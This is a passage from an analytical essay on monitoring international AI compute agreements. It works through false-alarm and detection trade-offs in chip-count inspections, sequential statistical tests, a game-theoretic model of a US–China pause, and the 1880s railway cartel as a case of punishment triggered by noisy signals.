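An agreement can add members without raising the group false-alarm rate per review or lowering detection if members accept longer reviews. If inspectors judge each state on 18 months of readings instead of nine, the surplus grows from 3 to about 4.2 standard deviations of the average, and detection among 20 states rises from 58% to about 93%, with the group false-alarm rate still 5% per review. To keep both that 5% rate and the original 91% detection, reviews would have to last about 11 months for two states, 17 for 20 states and 23 for 190.

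Detecting small breaches by lengthening reviews is much harder. The time needed is inversely proportional to the square of the breach's size, so for a surplus half as large, 2,500 chips, the 20-state agreement would need reviews of 69 months. Whether members can wait even 18 months depends on the response window, the time they have to act before a secret breach becomes decisive.

Longer reviews also help only if the breach lasts. If a state cheats for nine months and then complies for nine, the honest months dilute its surplus, and an 18-month review has a 25% chance of catching it. That is less than half the chance with a nine-month review timed to match the breach. A government that knows the review schedule could plan its cheating accordingly.

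The calculation also assumes that errors change from month to month, but some will not. The wrong efficiency figure for a state's older chips, for example, distorts every month's electricity reading in the same way, so averaging cannot remove the error. Suppose a tenth of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) comes from lasting errors like this one, and inspectors raise the threshold to allow for them. Detection among 20 states then falls from 58% to 29% with nine-month reviews and from 93% to 41% with 18-month reviews, and it could never exceed 64%, however long the reviews. I expect lasting errors in real chip counts to make up more than a tenth of the variance.

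### Checking again before accusing anyone

Inspectors can also keep the loose threshold and check again before accusing a state. Suppose they flag states at the 5% level, then visit each flagged state and count the chips in a sample of its buildings. On these visits, they wrongly confirm a breach in an honest state 10% of the time and correctly confirm a real one 95% of the time. An honest state then faces a false accusation with probability 5% × 10%, or 0.5% per review, and the chance of at least one false accusation among 20 honest states drops from 64% to about 9.5%. Inspectors catch a cheating state with probability 91% × 95%, or about 87%. If they relied on the readings alone and made the threshold strict enough to give each honest state the same 0.5% chance of a false accusation, they would catch only 66% of cheats.

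Tightening the visit threshold to 2.6% would lower the group rate to 5% and still leave detection at 81%, compared with 58% for the strict threshold alone. If all 20 states are honest, the 5% visit threshold sends inspectors to one state per review on average, which is cheap.

The results improve because a visit this accurate adds as much information as eight to nine more months of readings. Inspectors who waited 18 months and tested each state at 0.5% would do better still, at 95%, but the visit saves time and the effort of gathering more data on states that nobody suspects.

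Doctors also test in two stages. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, on tests for neglected tropical diseases, describes using a sensitive test to catch nearly everyone who might be infected, then a more specific one to confirm the real cases. The confirming test can be slower and more expensive because only people who tested positive need it. For a treaty, this is a reason to spend money on the visit. If the visit wrongly confirmed a breach only 1% of the time, the group rate would be 1%. Improving the visit can't raise detection above 91%, though, because the other 9% of cheating states are never visited. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about patients whom a poor initial test wrongly clears.

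Multiplying 5% by 10% assumes that whatever makes the monthly readings wrong will not also mislead the visitors. According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, medical researchers often make this assumption because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers seldom report how their tests' errors are related. The assumption can easily be wrong. Suppose the readings are too high because sales records credit a state with chips that a dealer sent elsewhere. If the visitors use the same records to estimate how many chips are in the buildings they did not enter, they will mistakenly confirm the surplus.

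Even partial overlap raises the group rate substantially. If a fifth of the false readings have a cause that is certain to mislead the visitors too, the group rate is 25% instead of 9.5%. If half do, it is 43%. If all do, it returns to 64% and the visits give no protection. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, a study of animal disease tests, measures this overlap on a scale where 0 means that two tests agree on wrong results only by chance and 1 means that they misdiagnose exactly the same animals. According to the paper, tests with similar procedures tend to be wrong together. A second estimate from electricity data would therefore be a poor check on a first one. A physical count would be much better, even if it were less precise.

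### Testing every month

The 5% group rate applies to each review, so with 20 honest states the chance of at least one false alarm over twelve nine-month reviews, or nine years, is 46%. Inspectors could divide the 5% across all twelve reviews as well as all 20 states, but then the chance of detecting a violation in any one review would be only 30%.

Continuous tests have no fixed review dates, and inspectors update an evidence ratio after every reading. This ratio is the probability of all the readings so far if the state held 105,000 chips, divided by their probability if it held 100,000. It starts at 1. Each month, inspectors multiply it by e^(*x* − ½), where *x* is the number of standard deviations by which the new reading exceeds 100,000. A reading of 100,000 multiplies the ratio by 0.61, a reading of 102,500 leaves it unchanged, and a reading of 105,000 multiplies it by 1.65. Inspectors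 raise an alarm when the ratio reaches *n*/0.05, which is 400 for 20 states.

This limits false alarms because, for an honest state, the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets. The gambler's chance of ever reaching 400 dollars is at most one in 400, because otherwise fair bets would make money on average. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939. Each honest state therefore has at most a 0.25% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the agreement, and the chance of any false alarm among 20 states is at most 5%. *Bayes, E-values and Testing (2026)* stresses that the limit holds regardless of when or why monitoring stops, so governments could check the ratio every month without weakening it. As with Bonferroni, the 5% limit holds even if errors coincide across states. It also slightly overstates the risk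 over any finite period, for reasons that *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values (2026)* sets out mathematically. In this example the ratio usually jumps past 400 instead of landing on it, and the true lifetime rate for the 20 states is nearer 3%.

For a cheating state, the natural logarithm of the ratio rises by half a unit a month on average. With 20 states the alarm level is 400, whose logarithm is about 6, so an alarm takes about 12 months. With two states the alarm level is 40 and the delay is about 7 months, and with 190 states the level is 3,800 and the delay is 16 to 17 months. The real averages would be about a month and a half longer because of the same overshoot. Multiplying the membership by ten adds less than five months to the delay. By comparison, nine-month reviews with a 5% group rate each would take 15 or 16 months on average to catch a cheating state among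 20, and they would have no lifetime limit on false alarms.

Lasting errors can cause false alarms here too. If an innocent mistake adds at least 2,500 chips to a state's readings every month, the state's ratio no longer tends to fall, and a false alarm is eventually certain. The lifetime guarantee holds only if an honest state's readings are right on average for as long as the agreement lasts.

### Breaches that begin late

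The 12-month delay assumes that the state cheats from the start. While a state is honest, the logarithm of its ratio falls by about half a unit a month. After one honest year it is near −6, and if the state then starts cheating, the logarithm takes 24 months to reach +6. After five honest years the delay is about 72 months, because each honest month adds about a month to it.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, study how to watch many streams of data for changes that may begin at any time. One way to catch a late breach is to start a fresh ratio every month and add them all up, so that the breach does not have to overcome years of honest readings. But this gives up the lifetime limit on false alarms, because each restart adds another chance of flagging an honest state, and the test will eventually flag one if monitoring never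 ends. Dandapanthula and Ramdas show that this is unavoidable for any test whose average time to a false alarm is finite, since a false alarm is then certain to occur eventually. They propose limiting false alarms in proportion to the expected length of monitoring instead.

They also describe a compromise that keeps the lifetime limit. Inspectors assign a weight to each month in which a breach could begin, with smaller weights for later months and a total of at most 1. Detecting a breach that begins in month 61 then takes more evidence than detecting one that begins in month 1, but the extra evidence grows only with the logarithm of the starting month. The table applies both ideas to the 20 states and ignores the small overshoot.

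| Test | Limit on false alarms among 20 states | Breach begins in month 1 | Month 13 | Month 61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single evidence ratio | 5% over the agreement's whole life | 12 months | 24 | 72 |
| Weighted starting months | 5% over the agreement's whole life | 13 | 22 | 28 |
| Monthly restart, ten-year agreement | 5% over ten years | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Monthly restart, open-ended | at least 20 years to the first one, on average | 17 | 17 | 17 |

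The single ratio performs best only if cheating starts almost immediately. A government that signs in good faith and changes its mind after an election or a rival's breakthrough seems at least as likely as one that cheats from the first day, and the restarting tests work far better against late cheating. The ten-year version looks attractive for agreements with an expiry date, since the guarantee doesn't need to outlast the treaty.

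### Cheats who know the test

A state that understands the rules can choose when and how to cheat. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) puts both kinds of test into a repeated game with any number of players. The players agree to act at random in fixed proportions, for instance to take one action 70% of the time, and each sees only the actions the others take. This makes honest behaviour hard to verify, much as noisy readings do, except that the noise comes from the players instead of an instrument. Every player follows a trigger strategy, cooperating until a signal crosses a threshold and then punishing forever. A single false alarm therefore ends cooperation permanently, so *q*, as defined earlier, is 1.

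Their continuous test is close to the one above. With *N* players and a total false-alarm limit of γ, they allow each player γ/*N* and raise an alarm when that player's evidence ratio reaches *N*/γ. They estimate what cheating would look like from the player's past actions, so they do not need to know it in advance. The chance that honest players ever punish each other is at most γ, and if the players care enough about the future, none of them gains much by cheating. But the proof covers only players who depart from the agreement in one constant way. A player with a long honest record could exploit the weakness in the table's top row, because its past actions would delay the alarm.

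Capitaine and colleagues' other test divides the game into batches of equal length. At the end of each batch, players compare what a player did with the agreed proportions, then forget the result when the next batch begins. Honest play in one batch can't offset cheating in a later one, so the test deters any pattern of cheating, including patterns that change over time. It also avoids a weakness of the continuous version, in which players have good reason to follow the plan at the start but might not later. However, as Dandapanthula and Ramdas found for restarting tests, each batch gives honest players another chance to fail, so wrongful punishment is certain eventually. In the 20-state example, with a 5% group rate in every nine-month review, it would come after 15 years on average.

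Capitaine and colleagues answer that it comes late enough, on average, for cooperation to still be worthwhile. They accept that this may not satisfy players who care about fairness or dislike risk, and recommend the continuous test for them. Governments are probably among those players.

Their theorem is a poor guide to how long a batch should be. For 20 players with two actions each, and a tolerated loss of a tenth of the benefits, the formula in their proof gives batches of about 1.4 million rounds, or more than 100,000 years if rounds are monthly. Batches of that length are sure to be long enough, though much shorter ones may also work. The theorem mainly shows that such a rule can exist for extremely patient players.

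### Whether honest states would join

False alarms can also keep states out of the agreement. A simple model makes the connection. Suppose that membership is worth 1 unit per review to an honest state, after the cost of complying, and that cheating would bring a further 10. An alarm, if it survives all the checks, leads to a sanction that costs the state *F*. With a false-alarm rate *a* and a detection probability *d*,

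- honest states join if *a* × *F* is less than 1;
- members comply if (*d* − *a*) × *F* is more than 10.

The sanction therefore has to be large enough to deter cheats and small enough that honest states will risk it.

| Test applied to each state | False-alarm rate | Detection | Smallest sanction that deters | Largest sanction honest states accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings alone, 5% level | 5% | 91% | 11.6 | 20 |
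| Readings, then a visit | 0.5% | 87% | 11.6 | 200 |
| Readings, then a visit that shares half the errors | 2.75% | 87% | 11.9 | 36 |
| Readings alone, group rate of 5% | 0.26% | 58% | 17.3 | 390 |

The 5% test leaves only a narrow range of workable sanctions. If cheating were worth 20 units instead of 10, the sanction would have to exceed 23, and honest states would rather stay out of the agreement. Separate visits raise the top of the range tenfold without weakening deterrence, but most of that gain disappears if the visits share errors. The strict threshold protects honest states best, but it misses so many cheats that the sanction has to be about 50% larger. With 190 members and the same false-alarm rate for the group as a whole, the sanction would have to be 31.

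In this version each state worries only about its own false alarms. If an alarm against any member suspended the agreement for everyone, the group rate would matter instead. At a group rate of 64%, honest states would join only if they would lose less than about 1.6 units from a suspension, compared with 20 units at a group rate of 5%. The model assumes that governments weigh sanctions by their average loss. A government that fears public humiliation would demand a lower risk of a false alarm.

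Monitoring also burdens the countries being monitored. *Agreements Have a Clock (2026)* models two countries that accept monitoring only if cooperation, even with that burden, is better for them than an open race. In its numerical example, finding a secret breach takes 18 months on average under the most monitoring they would accept.

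## How long a pause between two AI powers leaves for checking an alarm

Consultations and confirmation checks prevent false accusations, but they also give a state that is cheating time to pull ahead. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much time two countries would have for these checks. In Gan's main example, both countries agree to stop improving their most advanced AI for 36 months while they continue safety research, but either could secretly start again. Gan offers the model as a test for agreements such as Plan A, whose pause would last five years and begin when AI is more advanced.

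### Why the time runs down

Gan measures AI capability on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, AI can do the engineering work of building AI, and at 1 it outperforms human scientists in every field. A country working at full speed gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months. When the pause begins, one country (the leader) has just reached 0 and the other (the follower) is six months behind.

The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the gap each month, so it helps a lot at first and hardly at all once the follower has nearly caught up. The last stretch depends on the follower's own research, which is much slower. If research speeds were constant, the time needed to catch a leader that has stopped, divided by the original lead, would be

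(1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

where *u* is the progress the follower gets from diffusion divided by the progress it gets from its own research, at the moment the leader stops. If diffusion supplies four times as much, catching up takes about twice as long as the original lead. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months.

Gan took both the 12 months and the size of the lead as inputs from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. That post puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The lead is the better supported figure, since *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an Epoch AI finding that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023. The 12 months is a judgement, because nobody has observed a leading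 country halt.

During the pause, neither country's AI improves, but Gan assumes that both keep adding chips, doubling their computing power every six months. Quadrupling the computing power doubles the speed of research, so after two years the follower's own research would run four times as fast as at the start. If the follower cheats in month 24, it is as far behind as it was on the first day but catches up in 5.74 months instead of 12.

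The response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. The window shrinks even if both countries comply fully, and inspectors who compared only the two countries' best models would see no change. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would become unworkable in month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. A treaty that also froze chip stocks would stop the window from shrinking. This is a good argument for the cap on chip production that the MIRI draft allows but does not require.

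### How much monitoring the two countries need and will pay for

Gan gives each country a payoff for each of four outcomes:

- 2.5 if both pause;
- 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other does not react in time;
- 1.0 if both race;
- 0.6 if it keeps waiting while the other advances.

These payoffs come from assumed values. Survival is worth 1 and control over the future is worth 4, which the two countries share equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. If both pause, for example, each country's expected payoff is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

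The monitoring rate, *m*, is the average number of times per month that inspectors would find evidence against a cheating country. If the response window is *w* months, the chance that they find evidence in time is 1 − e^(−*m* × *w*). After a finding, the other country restarts and both race, because racing is worth 1.0 to the other country and waiting only 0.6.

Cheating does not pay if the average of 3.2 (not caught in time) and 1.0 (caught), weighted by their chances, is no more than the 2.5 from keeping the agreement. This requires

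*m* × *w* ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) = 0.383

Here a successful breakout is worth 2.2 more than a race, and cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race. A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring.

Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*. Neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

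| Month of the pause | Follower's window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Average wait for a finding (months) | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 15 | 0.70 |

The last column has to stay above 1.0, the payoff from racing, but it falls to that level in month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter cheating in month 24, but both countries would rather race than pay for it. Even before month 18.9, both countries will race if each expects the other to, regardless of the monitoring.

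### What consultation costs in time

The 18.9-month figure is based on the leader restarting as soon as it learns of a breach. If restarting takes one month, the last workable date moves up to month 14.8, and if it takes two, to month 10.9. Each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months.

Gan is referring to the time a country needs to restart its own programme, but a month spent listening to the other side's explanation uses up the window in the same way. Under the MIRI draft, an accused state has five days to explain itself and 24 hours to open a site. If the whole exchange takes a week, it shortens the workable period by about one month, which seems a small loss. A dispute that needs several visits, or a vote that one government delays, could easily take two months and shorten the period by eight.

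Cheaper monitoring makes up for some of this. At half the cost, cooperation is workable until month 31.8 if the response is immediate and until month 25.4 if it is delayed by two months. After month 31.8, the time left in the 36-month pause is shorter than the follower would need to catch up. At twice the cost, the two countries would never agree.

Governments could also use the weeks of consultation to prepare to restart. Those preparations might themselves look like a breach, so the agreement would have to specify which ones are allowed.

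### Why catching one cheat in three might be enough

At the start of the pause, a finding would take 31 months on average to arrive, so the chance that one arrives within the 12-month window is only 32%. That is enough to deter a state from breaking the agreement, because a 32% chance of ending up with 1.0 and a 68% chance of 3.2 average out to 2.5, the same as keeping the agreement. The chance needed to deter stays at 32% throughout the pause, but inspectors have less and less time to reach it.

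If deterrence needs so little detection, inspectors can set high alarm thresholds. In the chip-count example, a nine-month review caught 58% of cheats with the strict threshold for 20 states and 32% with the one for 190. Either rate would be just about enough here if the window were long enough for that review, but by month 12 the follower's window is already shorter than nine months. Seven monthly readings, about as many as fit in the critical window, would catch 44% of cheats with the threshold for 20 states but only 21% with the one for 190.

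The same figures mean that an attempted breakout would succeed 68% of the time, leaving rivals a 32% chance of finding out in time. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) explains why a government might find this intolerable. If the first state with superintelligence could disable its rivals' nuclear deterrents, those rivals would see its project as a threat to their existence and might attack data centres or chip factories to stop it.

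The 68% would not matter if the other side were sure to be deterred, because it would never try to break out. But at the minimum level of monitoring, deterrence depends on knowing the other side's payoffs, with no margin for error. If the follower valued a successful breakout at 3.5 instead of 3.2, deterring it would take a 40% chance of detection, and the agreement would stop working around month 10.

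Gan also considers a stricter standard, which caps the chance of a successful breakout at some level β and requires *m* to be at least ln(1/β)/*w*. For a 10% chance at the start of the pause, that is 0.19 findings a month, six times the level that deters a breakout and more than three times what the countries will pay for. Even if they spent all their gains from cooperation on monitoring, a breakout would still succeed 51% of the time. Monitoring costs would have to fall by about 70% to make the 10% standard affordable.

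### How much depends on the assumptions

The conclusion that the window shrinks as computing power grows seems solid. The dates depend heavily on inputs that Gan describes as illustrative, and no evidence supports the values given to survival and control.

The last workable date is earlier if the rivals are more alike. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. That is less than the critical window, so an agreement could not work even on the first day unless monitoring became much cheaper. Gan also fixes the leader's own breakout window at 12 months. If that window shrinks as computing power grows, the last workable date can fall to month 12.4.

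The time available to check an alarm also depends on what counts as a decisive breakout. Gan assumes that the leader loses its position as soon as the follower passes the frozen frontier. In the same example, though, a leader that waits out all 36 months before restarting still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6, even if the follower cheats from the first day. If reaching the top first is what counts, the follower's breakout is not decisive, and the leader has years rather than weeks to check an alarm. I think this is the most important open question in the model for anyone designing a consultation procedure.

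A higher risk of catastrophe weakens the threat to restart. The 40% chance of catastrophe used for a race is half the 80% that Gan's simulation produces. At 80%, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than join a race, so monitoring can't deter the follower, which has nothing to fear from being caught. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes believable after about six months. At this level of risk, cooperation is workable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

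Safety research can also lengthen the agreement. If both countries commit to the same amount and inspectors verify this, cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable, which moves the last workable date from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

Katzke and Futerman doubt this ranking of the payoffs, arguing that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous, even for the winner, that informed governments would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. They call this a trust dilemma, in which a state races only if it believes that others will. In Gan's formula, a breakout that has a lower payoff than cooperation does not need to be deterred, so monitoring would mainly reassure states. False alarms would then be more harmful, because a state that wants to cooperate could start racing only because it wrongly believed that its rival had.

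### Adding false findings

In Gan's game every finding is true. Gan notes that false findings would need a richer model and could make cooperation harder. The calculations from here on, which are not Gan's, add false findings to the same example as simply as possible.

Suppose that inspectors have a 0.2% chance each month of wrongly reporting a breach by each complying state, and that these errors are independent. Over 36 months, the chance of at least one false finding is 13% with two states and 76% with 20. Because a country in the game always restarts after a finding, a single false finding would end the pause. To keep the chance at 13% with 20 states, inspectors would have to cut the error rate to 0.02% per state per month.

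Even with two states, a 13% chance of a false finding does a lot of damage because it makes the agreement less valuable. In month 6, with 30 months to go, the chance is still 11%. If a false finding leaves both countries racing, the average gain from cooperating falls from 1.5 to 1.33. Cheating becomes more tempting, and the countries will spend less on monitoring. Together, these effects raise the critical window from 6.89 to about 10.2 months, almost exactly the follower's window in month 6. Cooperation therefore stops being workable around then, about a year earlier than without false findings.

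Consultation can recover much of this loss. Suppose it resolves nine out of ten false findings and never clears a country that cheated.

| Response to a finding | Last workable month |
|---|---|
| Restart at once, no consultation | 6 |
| Consult for one week | 17 |
| Consult for one month | 14 |
| Consult for two months | 10 |
| Consult for three months | 6 |

In this example a short consultation is clearly worthwhile, but a three-month one is no better than none. The result depends heavily on how well the consultation distinguishes honest states from cheats. If a real cheat had a one-in-four chance of being wrongly cleared, inspectors would need a third more findings to deter it, and even a one-week procedure would work only until month 7 or 8.

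The time limit also rules out slow statistical tests. The continuous test from the chip-count example took 12 months on average to catch a cheat among 20 states when the surplus moved the monthly reading by one standard deviation. To bring that average down to the critical window of 6.89 months, the surplus would have to move the reading by about 1.3 standard deviations, or 6,600 chips instead of 5,000. The test would then catch a little under half of breaches within the window. Deterrence requires catching only 32%, for which about 1.2 standard deviations would be enough. These figures assume the state cheats from the first month. If inspectors start a new ratio every month to catch breaches that begin later in a 36-month pause, the surplus would have to move the reading by about 1.7 standard deviations, or 8,300 chips. Less noisy measurements would let the same tests catch proportionally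 smaller surpluses.

Very fast responses are also dangerous. The AI Futures Project accepts that an international pause would leave a lot of computing power unused, which could lead to very fast progress if the agreement collapsed. Plan A's remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction". Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes a scheme in which the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips run only while China keeps sending encrypted permission. China's data centres are in Canada, under the same arrangement. A country that detects a breach destroys the other's data centres and stops sending permission. Forethought lists quick and reliable detection of violations as the scheme's first challenge.

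The order of those two steps matters because findings can be false. Destroying a data centre is irreversible, so a false finding would permanently deprive an honest country of its hardware. Withholding permission also stops the chips, but the other country can restore it after an explanation or a visit. If the rules required this step first and allowed destruction only after a confirmation check, the accused state could not use chips that need permission to advance during the consultation period. However, chips hidden elsewhere would keep running, and an honest country would lose its AI services during the check.

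## An American railway cartel whose price wars could start by mistake

In Gan's game, both countries race permanently after a single finding, true or false. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a gentler arrangement in a cartel, a group of firms that agree to hold back output and keep prices high. The members punish each other on evidence they know to be unreliable, then go back to cooperating. Green and Porter believed that the American railways had run a similar cartel in the 1880s.

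### A price that can fall for two reasons

In the model, several firms sell the same product, and each agrees to limit its output. Each firm knows its own output and the market price, but not how much the others produce. The price falls if a firm secretly sells more than its share, but it also falls when customers happen to want less, and the firms cannot observe demand directly. The price is therefore a noisy signal of compliance, and all the firms see the same one.

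The firms agree on a trigger price. When the market price drops below it, every firm goes back to competing for a fixed number of periods, whatever the price does in the meantime. Then they all return to their limited output until the price next falls below the trigger. While competing, each firm produces the amount that earns it the most given what the others produce, which economists call Cournot competition.

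A firm that produces more than its share earns more in that period but makes a price war more likely. Green and Porter's incentive condition requires the profit from selling slightly more than the agreed output to equal the added risk of a war multiplied by what a war would cost the firm. If the profit were larger, every firm would cheat.

The cost of a war depends on how much the agreement is worth. Let *a* again be the false-alarm rate, here the chance that the price falls below the trigger although everyone complies. A war lasts *T* − 1 periods, and β is the value today of one unit of profit received a period from now. If cooperation earns a firm one unit per period more than competition would, membership is worth

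1 / (1 − β + (β − β^*T*) × *a*)

units more than permanent competition. With no false alarms this is the value of one unit per period forever. Frequent false alarms and long wars both reduce it.

In an example that Green and Porter considered close to the railways, a period is a week, *a* is 2.5% and *T* is 11, so a ten-week war breaks out about once a year. Firms spend an average of ten weeks out of every 50 fighting, so if they care about future weeks almost as much as the present one, the wars cost them a fifth of what they gain from the cartel. One more war costs each firm about eight units rather than ten, because later wars would on average have taken up two of those weeks anyway. If a week of cheating brings in an extra half unit, firms will cheat unless it raises the chance of a war that week by at least 6.25 percentage points, from 2.5% to 8.75%.

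### Wars without a culprit

If the condition holds, no firm gains by cheating, so none does. All the firms can work this out, so when the price falls below the trigger they know weak demand is the cause, but they start a price war anyway. Green and Porter explain that if firms ignored low prices, they could cheat without being punished and the agreement would collapse. Once the others are competing, each firm does best by competing too, so nobody has to enforce the punishment.

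As noted earlier, the share of real alarms falls as deterrence improves. In this cartel it is zero. Green and Porter drew a similar lesson for competition policy. In their model, repeated price wars are a normal part of a stable cartel, although economists had usually read them as a sign that a cartel was falling apart. A treaty that members suspend from time to time could also be stable.

When the price falls, all the firms would be better off if they agreed to skip the price war just this once, and firms that can talk to each other will be tempted to do so. If they always skip it, the threat disappears. Consultation under a treaty has the same weakness. If governments accept whatever a flagged state tells them, *q* falls, but states also have less to lose by cheating. Consultation that includes a separate measurement avoids this problem, because honest states will pass the check more often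 than cheats.

Better information can make the price wars unnecessary. Green and Porter mention firms that divide a market by region. If one firm sold in another's territory, the other would quickly notice and retaliate, so no firm tries it and no retaliation takes place.

### A strict trigger or a short war

A cartel can set a high trigger price, which starts many wars, or a low one, which starts few. A low trigger seldom catches a cheat, so the wars have to be longer to deter one. A simplified version of the model, which is not Green and Porter's own, puts numbers on the choice. Each firm either complies or cheats by a fixed amount. Cheating earns half a unit a week and lowers the average price by one standard deviation of the noise, the noise follows a bell curve, and firms value future weeks as much as the present one. If *d* is the chance that cheating sets off a war, the share of the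 cartel's extra profit lost to wars, using the shortest war that deters, is

0.5 / (*d*/*a* − 1)

| Chance of a war each week, nobody cheating | Chance of a war, one firm cheating | Shortest war that deters | Extra profit lost to wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 50% | 2 weeks | 23% |
| 5% | 26% | 3 weeks | 12% |
| 1% | 9% | 6 to 7 weeks | 6% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 30 weeks | 3% |
| 0.01% | 0.33% | 160 weeks | 1.6% |

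Patient firms do best with a strict trigger and long, rare wars, because a very low price is much stronger evidence of cheating than a slightly low one. Cheating makes a war three times as likely at the loosest trigger and 33 times as likely at the strictest.

This advantage depends on the readings following a bell curve. If extreme readings mostly come from gross errors, such as the training tape loaded at NORAD in 1979, they are very weak evidence of cheating, and a stricter trigger gains nothing. The advantage also depends on the firms being patient. A firm that may be bankrupt in two years doesn't care about the third year of a price war, so a longer war adds nothing to the threat.

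The cartel can also let its members produce more. Porter (1981), in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, showed that the best agreement generally allows more output than would maximize the firms' joint profit in any single period. Near that most profitable point, a little extra output barely reduces the cartel's profit but makes cheating less tempting, so the price wars can be rarer or shorter. Members of a treaty could similarly set a chip limit slightly looser than they would ideally like.

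### More firms behind one price

The cartel has only one signal, so the chance of a mistaken price war is *a* whether there are two firms or 200. But as more firms join, each one's share of the market shrinks, so one firm's cheating moves the price less and is harder to tell from a dip in demand.

Suppose the table above describes two firms, and the effect of one firm's cheating on the price is proportional to that firm's market share. With five firms, cheating lowers the price by 0.4 standard deviations. At the 1% trigger, the war needed to deter it grows from under seven weeks to about 41, and the share of extra profit lost to wars rises from 6% to 29%. With 20 firms, cheating lowers the price by 0.1 standard deviations, and even an endless war would not deter it at any trigger in the table.

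Porter showed that a cartel's best total output never falls as the number of firms grows, and in the limit it reaches the Cournot level, which is what the firms would produce without a cartel. Noisier demand pushes output in the same direction. So a large group with one shared signal may still have an agreement, but it will hardly restrict anyone. Large groups with a separate signal for each member face a different problem, which the next section covers.

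### What the railway records show

The Joint Executive Committee was a legal cartel that controlled eastbound freight, mostly grain, from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. It set official rates and gave each railway a share of the traffic. In a 2022 lecture, the MIT economist Glenn Ellison described how its organiser, the consultant Albert Fink, hired people to count the loaded cars leaving Chicago. Each car had the railway's name painted on the side, so Fink knew every member's shipments precisely, but he could not see the secret discounts a railway might offer a grain shipper.

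The Committee could see how much each railway shipped but not the prices it charged, whereas in Green and Porter's model the price is public and the quantities are hidden. The Committee therefore had a signal for each member, as an AI treaty would. But a railway with an unusually busy week could have been lucky rather than cheating.

The surviving data cover 328 weeks, from January 1880 to April 1886. *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) reports that the official rate averaged about 25 cents per 100 pounds and ranged from 12.5 to 40 cents. Weekly shipments averaged about 25,000 tons, with a range of under 5,000 to over 76,000. Part of that variation came from ships on the Great Lakes, which carried grain more cheaply than the railways but could not sail when the lakes froze in winter.

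Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, tested whether changes in cost and demand alone could explain these prices, and rejected that explanation. He divided the weeks into cooperative and competitive ones, inferring from the data which were which. According to Ellison's account of the results, about 28% of the weeks were price wars. The average rate was 28 cents in cooperative weeks and 16 cents in wars. After allowing for costs and other factors, Porter estimated that the cooperative price was about 70% higher. In the first war, the official rate fell from 35 cents to 16 in a single week, which no change in the cost of running trains could explain.

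Porter also estimated that a 1% higher price reduced shipments by about 0.8%. By that estimate, the railways carried roughly a third less grain when they cooperated, and earned about 11% more revenue from it. Ellison later allowed for high demand in one week, which tends to carry over into the next, and estimated a reduction of 1.8%. On a scale from 0, charging only the cost of carriage, to 1, charging what a monopoly would, the cooperative weeks were at about 0.34 using Porter's figures and 0.85 using Ellison's.

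The railways' switching between high and low prices does not prove that they followed Green and Porter's rule, because a cartel that kept breaking down and re-forming would show the same pattern. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, therefore tested two other predictions of the rule, that price wars come in unbroken spells and that they follow readings that look like cheating.

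The data fit the first prediction well. When the railways cooperated one week, they had about a 97% chance of cooperating the next, and when they were at war, they had about a 93% chance of still being at war. The data fit the second prediction less well. A war was somewhat more likely after one railway had carried an unusually large share of the grain, and after an unexpected movement in total demand. (Ellison wrote low demand on his slides but said high demand in the lecture.) Both effects were only marginally significant and too weak to deter cheating. A railway that cheated to gain an extra 10% of the market would have raised the chance of a war by only a few percentage points, so cheating would have been profitable.

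Ellison offers several explanations. Fink may have been too slow to start wars, or he may have used a better trigger that the data do not capture. The dates of the wars may also be wrong, because the records list official rates, not the rates shippers paid. Ellison also found some evidence of secret price cuts in weeks when demand was suspiciously high, so some of the wars may not have been mistakes.

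Mariuzzo and Walsh found evidence pointing the other way. They compared grain prices in New York with the prices traders had expected, which they inferred from contracts for future delivery. Price wars tended to follow errors in those expectations, and unusual market shares did not explain the wars. No railway controlled the New York grain market, so this is the best evidence that the cartel sometimes punished its members for bad luck. But all of these studies rely on the same few years, and Ellison counted only 8 to 11 wars, too few to tell how many were false alarms.

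### Wars as railways joined

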